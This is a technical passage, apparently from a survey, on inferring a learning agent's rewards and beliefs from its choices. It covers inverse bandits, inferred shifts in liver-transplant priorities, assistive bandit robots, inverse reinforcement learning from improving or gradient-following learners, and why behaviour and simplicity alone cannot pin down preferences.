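The reference arm, "ref", is the arm she pulled most often over the whole record. The observer uses it because he can't see which arm is best.

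The formula is exact if the learner follows this rule precisely and the observer knows her choice probabilities at every step, the spread of her starting beliefs, and how noisy the rewards are. He can then calculate the later spreads, because with normally distributed beliefs and noise they depend only on how often she has pulled each arm. For example, if her starting belief and the noise both have a variance of 1, the spread after n pulls is 1/√(1 + n).

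Take two arms, with v as the normal distribution function. She has pulled one arm 99 times, so its spread is 0.1, and the other about ten times, so its spread is 0.3. If she picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, v⁻¹ gives 0.842 and −0.842. She must believe that the first arm is better by

0.1 × 0.842 + 0.3 × 0.842 = 0.337

If the observer had put the first probability at 0.81 instead of 0.80, he would have calculated 0.351, which is hardly different. But if it rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the gap rises from 0.82 to 0.93. The same error of 0.01 now matters more than seven times as much, because someone who almost always picks the first arm would behave in nearly the same way if she thought it slightly better still. Petriconi and colleagues bound the error in the gap by

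(σ_ref + σ_a) × c × η

where η is the largest error in the probabilities and c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range in which they might lie. The slope has no upper limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

They therefore use the formula only in what they call relevant rounds, when the learner is still exploring. In these rounds she pulls an arm other than the reference, and both arms have a probability of at least a threshold γ. A higher threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use.

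Their bounds for a whole record apply to an average that sums the errors in the relevant rounds but divides by the number of all rounds, so it can approach zero just because the learner has stopped exploring. In their simulations, the average error over relevant rounds alone levelled off while the whole-record average kept falling. A longer record therefore doesn't necessarily improve the estimates that the observer does make.

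In practice, a single pull also reveals very little about the probability that the learner chooses that arm. Petriconi and colleagues get round this by considering learners who update their beliefs only after a batch of pulls. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often the learner pulls each arm. With four arms and 20,000 pulls in batches of 1,000, their formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every frequency is within 0.064 of the true probability. An error of that size would shift the gap in the example by roughly 0.1. Batches of 2,000 reduce the bound to 0.043, but the learner then updates her beliefs only ten times in total.

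In 100 runs of this set-up, with arms whose mean rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, larger batches did give better frequency estimates. Each probability was also estimated from the previous 20, 50 or 100 pulls of a learner who updates continuously. These estimates generally improved as the learner's behaviour settled, but there is no proof that this method works.

The learner may also follow a slightly different rule from the one the observer assumes. Suppose the learner in the example is a true Thompson sampler who picks the first arm with probability 0.8. The difference between her two random draws has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.316, but the formula in effect uses 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4. Her estimates are therefore 0.266 apart, and the observer's answer of 0.337 is about a quarter too high.

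Petriconi and colleagues extend their bound to such mismatches, as long as the two rules give similar probabilities. They tested it on Thompson sampling and two other randomised algorithms, and the errors stayed bounded. But in these tests the observer knew the exact probabilities, γ was 0.4, and they kept only the runs in which the mismatch was small enough for the theorem to apply. With four arms, a threshold of 0.4 restricts the analysis to moments when the learner is almost evenly divided between two of them.

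### Changing priorities in liver transplants

In most real decisions, the options change from one occasion to the next. When a donor liver becomes available, someone has to choose among the patients waiting that day, and every patient is different. A contextual bandit represents such a choice by giving each option a list of features. An option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the agent has to learn the weights from experience.

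In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to infer how an agent's beliefs about the weights have changed over time from only the options and the agent's choices. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes their paper as the only known work that directly considers the inverse problem for bandits. That description overlooks Guo and colleagues, but it gives an idea of how small the literature is.

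The first method assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent draws a set of weights from its current belief, as in Thompson sampling, and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on them. The observer starts with a guess at the true weights and the agent's initial belief. The observer then samples rewards the agent might have received that would make its choices plausible, adjusts the guesses to make those rewards more probable, and repeats. The second method drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that the agent's beliefs change smoothly, with large jumps unlikely from one choice to the next.

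They applied the second method to American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, using eight features to describe each match between an organ and a patient. In 2000, two of the least important features were creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work, and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Both became much more important during the following decade, less important towards its end, and more important again from 2015.

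The history of transplant policy fits this well. In 2002 the United States introduced a severity score called MELD, which gives creatinine and INR the most weight. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for patients whose condition the score doesn't reflect, such as those with liver cancer, and a cap on these exceptions followed in 2015. The method had no information about these events. It also found that bilirubin, another part of the score, gained importance only in 2008, which nobody had specifically predicted.

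This is good evidence that the method can detect a change in behaviour and roughly date it, but weaker evidence about beliefs. Doctors may follow a new rule without learning anything new about who benefits from a transplant, and the method would describe them the same way if only their goals had changed. Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions, only how an agent is effectively behaving.

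To check accuracy, they needed agents whose beliefs they knew, so they had simulated agents make the choices for the real organs and patients. They estimated the true weights from how long transplant patients survived. The table gives the average error in the inferred beliefs, summed over all eight weights, with standard errors over five runs in brackets.

| Simulated agent | Equal weights (baseline) | Expert model | Bayesian learner model | Smooth-change model |
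|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights | 0.477 (0.00) | 0.252 (0.24) | 0.120 (0.03) | 0.201 (0.02) |
| Thompson sampling | 0.395 (0.03) | 0.206 (0.09) | 0.140 (0.01) | 0.178 (0.01) |
| Upper confidence bounds | 0.391 (0.03) | 0.241 (0.19) | 0.121 (0.01) | 0.152 (0.04) |
| Greedy, with no deliberate exploration | 0.385 (0.02) | 0.248 (0.20) | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.149 (0.03) |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.262 (0.02) | 0.234 (0.01) | 0.150 (0.01) |
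| Learns at a steady rate | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.165 (0.01) | 0.153 (0.01) | 0.134 (0.01) |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.154 (0.01) | 0.147 (0.02) | 0.140 (0.01) |

The new methods had the lowest errors for every agent, but in the first four rows, the expert model's standard errors are too large for five runs to establish a difference between it and the new methods. The expert model did badly even on the agent who already knew the weights, the only agent it describes correctly. The clearest result is for the agent who learns everything at once. For this agent, the expert model did slightly worse than assuming that all features matter equally, and the smooth-change model did much better than either, even though the agent's beliefs do not change smoothly.

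Fitting the expert model separately to five or ten parts of the record generally increased the error, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.42. Each fit has less data and can't use information from neighbouring parts. Splitting a record is therefore better for checking whether an agent is learning than for measuring that learning.

A later method, *IBCB* (2024), handles both deterministic and randomised learners who update in batches, and reduces the inference to a quadratic programming problem, which is fast to solve. Its fit to test data was about 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the expert model, a difference smaller than the reported spread.

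### Helping someone who is still finding out

The observers described so far only watch the learner. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that tries to help a person who doesn't yet know what she likes. In one of the paper's examples, the robot organises her desk while she is still trying out different arrangements. In each round she suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and she experiences the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

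If the person already knew which arm was best and only made occasional random mistakes, the robot could keep its expected total regret below a fixed limit, however long they continued, by always pulling the arm she had suggested most often. In an ordinary bandit problem, even the best learner's regret keeps growing.

The same robot can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose she knows the value of one arm, and the other is better but unfamiliar. She tries the unfamiliar arm, has bad luck, and suggests the known arm from then on. The robot takes this as a preference and pulls the known arm every time, so she never gets the experience that would change her mind. A more careful robot also pulls each arm occasionally, whatever she suggests, but does so less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average regret goes to zero if the arm she suggests most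 often is the one with the best average so far.

A person who learns well on her own isn't necessarily easy to help. A person following the win-stay-lose-shift rule suggests the same arm again if the last pull gave a reward of 1, and a random different arm if it gave 0. On her own, she would keep pulling bad arms forever. But the robot can infer from each suggestion exactly what reward the last pull gave, so it can follow the best possible bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself.

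Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms and 50 pulls. They trained a neural network to help each kind of person, and compared it with one trained to help an expert who makes random mistakes. In a separate test, an observer watched five pulls and inferred the arms' success rates. The inference columns of the table give the log-density the observer assigned to the true rates. An observer who saw no pulls would score zero, and higher is better. The other columns show how much the robot's help added to the person's total reward.

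| Simulated person | Inference, correct model | Inference, expert model | Help, correct model | Help, expert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10 per cent random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy upper confidence bounds | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

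For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert was worse informed than if he had seen nothing. Robots that made this assumption did harm in four of the five cases. Even a robot with the correct model didn't help the Gittins learner, who was already close to the best possible play. The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained the most, and her regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Learners whose first five choices carried more information about the best arm tended to have lower regret when assisted, with a correlation of −0.82.

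Using the wrong model of learning was also risky, since a robot trained for the Gittins learner made things worse for nearly all the other learners. The safest assumption was that the person picks the best arm so far but occasionally chooses at random, which helped all four learners who had room to improve. Real people may not resemble any of the simulated learners, which Chan and colleagues list as a significant limitation. A small follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), moves towards more complex behaviour by letting the robot directly observe how variable each arm is.

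In another version, the robot chooses in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. It learns about her preferences only when it lets her choose. The network trained to help a learner first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that she could find out what rewards they gave. It then let her choose for a while, and spent the remaining rounds pulling the arm she seemed to prefer. The network trained to help an expert skipped the first stage, because an expert would have learned nothing from it.

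## Recovering rewards from policies that improve over time

An observer can infer a learner's rewards without modelling her beliefs if he knows how she improves her policy. Suppose she follows one policy for a while and then replaces it with a better one. The change is evidence of what she wants, because a change that improves her policy under one reward function can worsen it under another.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem with a story. Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather. Her friend Bob doesn't share a language with either of them, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves. If he succeeds, he may end up playing better than both of them, because he would be pursuing the aim of the game rather than copying Alice's moves.

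### One soft improvement

We start with an observer who knows both policies exactly, the environment, and the rule that led from one policy to the other. If the learner switched to the best action in every state, the observer would find out only which action was best. Jacq and colleagues therefore assume that, on top of her reward, the learner gets a bonus for variety equal to α times the entropy of her choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a choice made with certainty has zero.

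She first works out Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then going on with her old policy π₁, including later bonuses. Her new policy is

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1/α, except that the values assume she will behave in future as she has in the past.

Suppose a learner can either take a voucher worth 1 or enter a room with two machines and play one of them once. One machine pays 2 and the other pays nothing. At first she makes every choice by tossing a coin. If α is 1 and there is no discounting, the room is worth an average of 1 plus a bonus of 0.69. Under her new policy, she enters the room with probability 2/3 and, once inside, picks the better machine with probability 0.88.

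She valued the room as if she would choose between its machines by tossing a coin. An observer who mistook her policy for an expert's would therefore misjudge the voucher, even if he knew what the machines paid. He would assume she had allowed for usually picking the better machine, which would make the room worth 2.13 to her. To explain why she still takes the voucher one time in three, he would have to conclude that the voucher was worth 1.43.

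To correct for this, take the logarithm of the update rule:

α ln π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − α ln Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the state, and adding a function of the state to Q has the same effect as potential-based shaping of the reward. So α ln π₂ gives the values of her actions under the old policy for a shaped version of her reward, r̄. These values must satisfy the Bellman equation for the old policy:

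α ln π₂(a | s) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π₁(a′ | s′) [α ln π₂(a′ | s′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)]

The inner sum is −α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in the next state. Rearranging gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ Σ P(s′ | s, a) KL(π₁ ‖ π₂ at s′)

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side of the equation. The first term is the logarithm of a choice probability, which is the reward that can "explain" any expert's behaviour. The second corrects for the learner having evaluated her actions under a policy she no longer follows, and it is larger for actions that lead to states where her behaviour has changed a lot.

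In the arcade, the divergence in the back room is 0.43, the amount by which the observer had overestimated the voucher. With the correction, the total recovered reward is −1.10 for taking the voucher, −0.10 for playing the better machine and −2.10 for playing the other one. The true totals are 1, 2 and 0, so each recovered total is 2.10 too low, but the differences between them are correct.

Once the learner stops changing, the divergence is zero and only the logarithm remains. In this model, an observer can therefore learn as much about the reward from a single early improvement as from the finished expert's policy. In both cases, the observer can't tell at which point along the path the learner receives her reward. Jacq and colleagues remove this ambiguity only for rewards that depend on the state alone, in deterministic environments, where they can recover the reward up to a constant.

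A test of the formula on a small grid used a random policy and its first soft improvement. These policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible score. This confirms the algebra, but the learner followed the assumed rule exactly and the observer knew both policies.

### Estimating the policies from what the learner does

An observer usually sees actions rather than their probabilities, so Jacq and colleagues estimate each policy from a stretch of behaviour. They calculate a shaped reward for each improvement, then look for a single reward function that agrees with all of these rewards, allowing a different shaping for each one. On larger tasks, they start the search from a reward that makes the learner's last observed behaviour likely, as ordinary imitation would.

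They tested this on the grid with four kinds of learner and 1,000 observed actions per policy. The observer assumed that every learner made soft policy improvements with α = 0.7, although the soft learners used 0.3. In the table, the observer's score is the true score of an agent trained on the recovered reward. Scores are averages over ten runs, with the spread in brackets where reported.

| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
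|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 (0.24) | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 (0.61) | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 (0.78) | 3.99 (0.88) | 50 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 3.95 (0.49) | 1.76 (2.64) | 10 |

The observer did better on average than three of the four learners, and slightly worse than the Q-learner. So the method can work even when its assumptions about how the learner improves are somewhat wrong, at least in a small grid.

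Jacq and colleagues then used four simulated robots, with a learner trained by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm. The new agent began by copying the learner's last observed policy and then trained on the recovered reward. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the new agent reached 1.54 with a robot arm (Reacher), 1.40 with a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and 1.53 with a four-legged robot (Ant). Copying alone would have scored about 1, so the recovered reward helped. But the learners had stopped training early, so these scores don't show that the new agent could beat an expert.

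With the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, the new agent scored −0.99, far below the learner's starting point. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the hopper often falls during early training and that the observer mistakes lying on the ground for something rewarding. They tested every recovered reward in the environment it came from, so the scores don't show whether the rewards would still produce good behaviour if the environment changed.

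### Following the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that people and many learning algorithms don't improve at every step. They assume instead that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that increases her expected reward fastest, even if a particular adjustment turns out badly. In one of their examples, a driver learning a new circuit makes mistakes that help show which situations she wants to avoid.

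The learner's policy has adjustable parameters, such as how early she brakes before a bend. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and comfort, and the observer wants to find the weights. With one parameter and one feature, her update is

change in parameter = step size × gradient per unit of reward weight × reward weight

The gradient per unit of weight is the rate at which the learner's expected total of the feature rises with her policy parameter. The observer can estimate this without knowing how much she values the feature. If her parameter moves by 0.02, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient per unit of weight is 0.4, then the reward weight is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 0.5.

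If the observer doesn't know the step size, he can only work out that the step size times the weight is 0.05. A weight of 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 fits the data as well as a weight of 5 with a step size of 0.01. He can still tell that she values the feature, since step sizes are positive. With several features, he can recover the direction of the weights, meaning their signs and ratios. He might learn that she cares twice as much about speed as about comfort, but not how much she cares about either.

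With more parameters and steps, the observer chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the changes he saw and the changes the weights predict. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. If the step sizes are also unknown, he alternates between finding the best weights for the current step sizes and the best step sizes for the current weights.

We can recover the reward weights only if the features affect the learner's updates in different ways. If no small change in her driving would alter how much of a feature she gets, we can't infer that feature's weight from her updates. We also can't separate the weights of two features that always rise and fall together. When she reaches the best policy, the gradient is zero and her policy stops changing. An expert whose policy never changes could be indifferent to all the features, but a learner who is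 still updating must care about at least one of them.

Watching more steps doesn't correct every error in the estimated gradients. In the same example, if the observer estimates the gradient as 0.3 on half the steps and 0.5 on the other half, his average is right. But the least-squares weight settles at 0.47 instead of 0.5, however many steps he watches, because the formula squares the estimates. The error bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove has a similar term, which shrinks only if the observer estimates each gradient more accurately. In their experiments this term had no noticeable effect.

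*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a similar calculation to estimate a whole reward function while the agent is still learning. The observer reconstructs each gradient by dividing the difference between successive parameter values by a step size, then builds up an estimate of the reward from these gradients. He can't choose where the learner evaluates the gradient, so he can only use the points she visits.

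### Tests with gradient learners

Ramponi and colleagues began with a grid whose five regions had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. An observer who knew the learner's policy parameters could recover the weights from a single learning step if he had enough trajectories (recorded runs through the grid) to estimate the gradient well. With only five short trajectories per policy, he needed several steps. They normalised the true and recovered weights before comparing them, so the test measured whether he found the right direction for the weights but not their scale.

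They then had the observer estimate the policies, and compared their gradient method with the earlier method of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner. The gradient method recovered the weights for all four, even though only one used a policy-gradient algorithm. The earlier method failed on that learner and needed more steps than the gradient method for two of the others.

The gradient method also found a good reward function for the hopper, where the earlier method failed again. It succeeded with the robot arm, but the new agent learned more slowly than the original learner. The comparison on the robots isn't quite fair, because the two observers had different problems. For the hopper, Ramponi and colleagues gave their observer only two features to weigh, the distance moved and the squared size of the action, while the other observer had to fit a neural network. A good choice of features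 may explain part of the difference in results.

Both methods require knowing which trajectories came from the same policy. A learner who updates after every attempt leaves only one trajectory per policy, which is too little data to estimate that policy well. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, group neighbouring trajectories into bundles and estimate one policy for each bundle. They assume that the learner follows the gradient in small steps of known size, but they represent her reward with a neural network instead of a list of features.

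A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. But at the settings in their experiment, with bundles of 15 trajectories and a discount factor of 0.999, the bound guarantees nothing unless the choice probabilities of successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

Neural networks with different parameters can give the same choice probabilities, so a difference between two estimated networks may not correspond to anything the learner did. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the last layer of each network.

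The test used a grid of 49 squares, and the learner made 5,000 attempts of 15 moves each. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The observer in this test knew the structure of the learner's network. When the observer used a different structure, the average score ranged from 46.9 to 57.9. The estimated rewards varied most for squares that the learner had rarely visited. The rough shape of the reward function was visible after the first 750 attempts.

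Only some of the earlier gradient experiments assumed known policy parameters, although Sivakumar and colleagues say this of the earlier experiments in general. The comparison of four learners used estimated policies. Sivakumar and colleagues' new contribution is the method for records that don't show when the policy changed.

### What low regret reveals

All of these observers assume a particular rule for how the agent improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn under weaker assumptions. They answer with theorems and report no experiments.

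The only initial assumption about the learner is that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her total regret over T choices is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. Each option gives the same reward every time, between 0 and 1. The observer sees her choices but not her rewards.

The observer can find a good option by always guessing that the learner's previous choice is the best one. If he acted on this guess, he would make her choices one step later, so his total loss would be at most f(T) + 1, where f(T) bounds her loss over T choices. For example, if she loses at most 50 over 10,000 choices, he would lose at most 51. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar result for environments with several states, where the observer remembers her last choice in each state.

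Her choices may still reveal nothing about the size of the rewards. Suppose she has two options and always takes the first. She has zero regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 1/2. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so he has to give the same estimate. As points on a plane, the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so no estimate can be closer than 0.35 to both. For at least one of them, his total error after T guesses is therefore at least 0.35 × T, and his average error never goes to zero. Telling him the sum of the rewards would not help, because it is 1 in both cases.

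The problem can remain even when the learner tries the second option. If she tries each option once and then keeps to the best, her regret is still low, and she makes the same choices whether the second-best option gives a reward of 0.9 or 0, as long as the best gives 1.

This is consistent with the bandit results, where an observer could recover the gaps between arms because he knew exactly how the learner decided when to abandon one. Petriconi and colleagues call this a white-box setting. An observer who knows only that the learner's regret is low can't tell why the learner neglects an arm. The learner may have found that arm to be far worse than the best one, or it may never try a suboptimal arm twice.

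### When it is enough to count choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a Boltzmann-rational learner. She chooses according to her current estimates of the rewards, with a constant β that the observer knows. Her estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. At any finite β, she still occasionally chooses the worse options, so her choices keep revealing how much worse she thinks they are.

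The observer counts how often she has chosen each option over the whole record. If p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a, his estimate of the difference between two rewards is

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(p(a) / p(b))

Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so he also needs to know their sum to fix the individual values.

Suppose a listener gets a reward of 1 from jazz and 0 from folk, and β is 1. Once she knows this, she chooses jazz 73.1 per cent of the time. But for her first 100 songs she doesn't know which she prefers, so she chooses each half the time. After 1,000 songs, her expected share of jazz is 70.8 per cent, which gives an estimated reward difference of 0.89 instead of 1. After 10,000 songs, the estimate is 0.99.

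This error arises because the learner based her early choices on poor estimates. In the theorem, it is at most proportional to f(t)/t, where f(t) is now the total error in her estimates over the first t choices. Another error arises because the observer sees her choices but not their probabilities. Her actual share of jazz varies by chance, which typically shifts his estimate of the difference by about 0.07 after 1,000 songs and 0.02 after 10,000. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor. If f(t) grows like √t, both errors shrink at nearly the same rate, but the logarithm makes the bound on the observer's error larger.

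The theorem divides both terms by the probability of the option that the learner chooses least often. If she almost never chooses an option, a small error in its share causes a large error in its estimated reward. The bound is also very loose. After 10,000 songs, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that each estimated reward is within about 0.4 of the true one, but the typical error in this example is about 0.01.

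The estimator is the stationary method. An observer who assumed the listener was an expert with fixed Boltzmann-rational behaviour would also count her choices and take the same logarithm, ignoring their order. So the theorem describes when ignoring learning does little harm. The observer doesn't have to discard the early data, because later choices gradually outweigh it. In the simulations, an observer who ignored learning had hardly improved on his prior after 181 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens over a long record, because 181 runs may not be enough.

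A constant β is essential. The visitor who tried the slow alley once and never returned also settled on accurate estimates, but she stopped making mistakes altogether. An observer who assumed a β of 1 per minute would estimate that she prefers the main road by 2.2 minutes after ten days, 4.6 after a hundred and 6.9 after a thousand. His estimate passes the real difference of 4 minutes and keeps rising for as long as she stays, because he assumes that she would still take the alley occasionally if it were only a little worse.

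When there are several states, the observer applies the same formula to the learner's choices in each one. The theorem gives less weight to states she rarely visits, where he has little data. He learns how much better one action is than another in a given state, counting the rewards that follow, but he can't compare states because the values in each one are known only up to a constant. Changing these constants changes the rewards by potential-based shaping, so the method leaves the same ambiguity as the formula that Jacq and colleagues derived from two successive policies.

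Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer of a Boltzmann-rational learner could also predict the choice probabilities that her true rewards imply. They measure the error in each prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single state, they conjecture that the total error over T predictions grows no faster than

β × √(number of options × T)

For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture the same dependence on β and T, multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The theorem on rewards already limits this error, since similar rewards imply similar choice probabilities. But that limit is weak when any option is rare, and it applies only after the learner has tried every option. The conjectured bounds have neither restriction. A proof would also guarantee that the observer could find a good option from the beginning of the record. They also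 leave open whether their existing bounds are as tight as possible and whether the results still hold when an option's reward varies between trials.

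## Telling costs apart from beliefs, noise and changing goals

The methods in the last two sections mostly work because the observer knows how the learner turns experience into choices. If he doesn't know that, or what she believed at the start, several explanations can fit her behaviour equally well. To choose between them, he has to see her in different circumstances or find another kind of evidence, since more behaviour of the same kind won't help.

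### Dislike or doubt

Suppose the visitor may dislike the alley, so that each trip down it is as bad for her as one that takes d minutes longer. She believes the alley takes 2 minutes with probability q and 9 minutes otherwise. The main road takes M minutes. If M is between 2 + d and 9 + d, she would use the alley every day if she knew it was fast, and never if she knew it was slow.

A trial costs her 9 + d − M extra minutes if the alley is slow. If it is fast, she saves M − 2 − d minutes on every day of her stay. So she tries it on the first morning if her stay in days is longer than

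(1 − q)(9 + d − M) / (q(M − 2 − d))

Suppose the observer watches many visitors who share the same d and q but stay for different lengths of time. The main road takes 5 minutes. Visitors who stay for four days or more try the alley, and those who stay for three days or fewer don't. They may dislike the alley as much as an extra minute of travel and give it a 0.4 chance of being fast, which makes the threshold 3.75 days. The threshold is the same if they don't mind the alley at all and give it only a 0.262 chance of being fast. The two kinds of visitor also behave identically after the trial, because both keep using a fast alley and abandon a slow one. As long as the main road takes 5 minutes, watching more visitors won't show the observer which kind they are.

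The table shows four of the many combinations that fit. A negative d means that she likes the alley.

| Dislike d (minutes) | Chance q that the alley is fast | Threshold if M = 5 (days) | Threshold if M = 3.5 (days) | Uses a fast alley if M = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.167 | 3.75 | 9.0 | yes |
| 0 | 0.262 | 3.75 | 10.3 | yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.75 | 19.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.615 | 3.75 | never tries it | no |

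Shortening the main road to 3.5 minutes separates the explanations, because the alley can then save less time and a dislike of it cancels a larger share of the saving. On a 15-day stay, a visitor who only doubts that the alley is fast will try it, but one who dislikes it by a minute won't. The change has to be large enough, because at 4.8 minutes the two visitors' thresholds for trying the alley are stays of 4.2 and 4.3 days, and no whole number of days lies between them.

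The observer can also wait until she knows whether the alley is fast or slow. If it is fast, he can offer her a main road that takes 2.5 minutes, and if it is slow, one that takes 9.5 minutes. She has nothing left to learn by then, so her choice depends only on her tastes. Once he knows d, he can work out q from her earlier decision about whether to explore.

Or he can ask her what she expected. If she says 0.4, he infers that d is 1. An error of 0.05 in her answer would shift his estimate by about 0.3 minutes, so even a rough answer is useful if she is honest and remembers correctly.

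Sometimes the observer doesn't need to separate the explanations. All four rows predict the same behaviour for every length of stay, as long as the main road takes 5 minutes. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even when the costs behind them remain ambiguous. But the observer would need to know which row is true to say whether she would be glad if the town cleaned up the alley.

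### Dislike or carelessness

Noise adds a third unknown, β. As with the commuter, the observer can't separate β from the difference in cost while both roads stay the same. If the visitor knows that the alley is fast and the main road takes 5 minutes, a dislike of the alley equivalent to one extra minute, with a β of 1 per minute, gives the same choice probabilities as no dislike with a β of 2/3 per minute.

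To separate carelessness from dislike, the observer can vary the main road's time and record how often she takes the alley. With a fast alley, the logarithm of the odds that she takes it is

β × (M − 2 − d)

She uses the two roads equally often when M is 2 + d, so he can work out her dislike, d, from that value of M. How sharply her choices change around that point gives him β. If she splits her mornings evenly at 3 minutes and takes the alley on 88 mornings in 100 at 5 minutes, then d is 1 and β is 1. This works because he already knows what a minute costs her, and because he assumes she is equally careful however long the main road takes. If she pays more attention when more is at stake, he will get both numbers wrong.

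### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All these tests also assume that the visitor plans sensibly for her whole stay. Suppose she doesn't mind the alley and thinks it has a 0.262 chance of being fast, but never plans more than nine days ahead. On a 15-day stay with a 3.5-minute main road, she won't try the alley, so the observer will conclude that she dislikes it. He would correct this mistake by running the test with the 2.5-minute road, but she might depart from his model in some other way that affects that test too.

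Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function when their biases and errors are unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Even if an observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can produce the right behaviour there as well.

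Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some of them are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation is that the visitor wants nothing and just carries out her policy. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A program for either explanation needs little more than the policy, and every explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to generate that policy.

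A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's preferences would have to include such details. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it.

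Another of their results doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants short walks and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants long walks and always picks the worst plan for getting them. A programmer can turn one explanation into the other by adding two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

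The result holds only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. It also applies only to observers who assume nothing beyond simplicity. People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and say that no amount of observation can supply them. One reasonable example is that most visitors would rather walk for 2 minutes than for 9. The proof doesn't show that such assumptions are wrong, but an observer who relies on them should say what they are.

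Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker game. Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his manner that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call. We could find out which is right by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which is the same test as offering the visitor a choice once she knows the alley. In practice this would persuade almost anyone, although it still assumes that Alice isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants.

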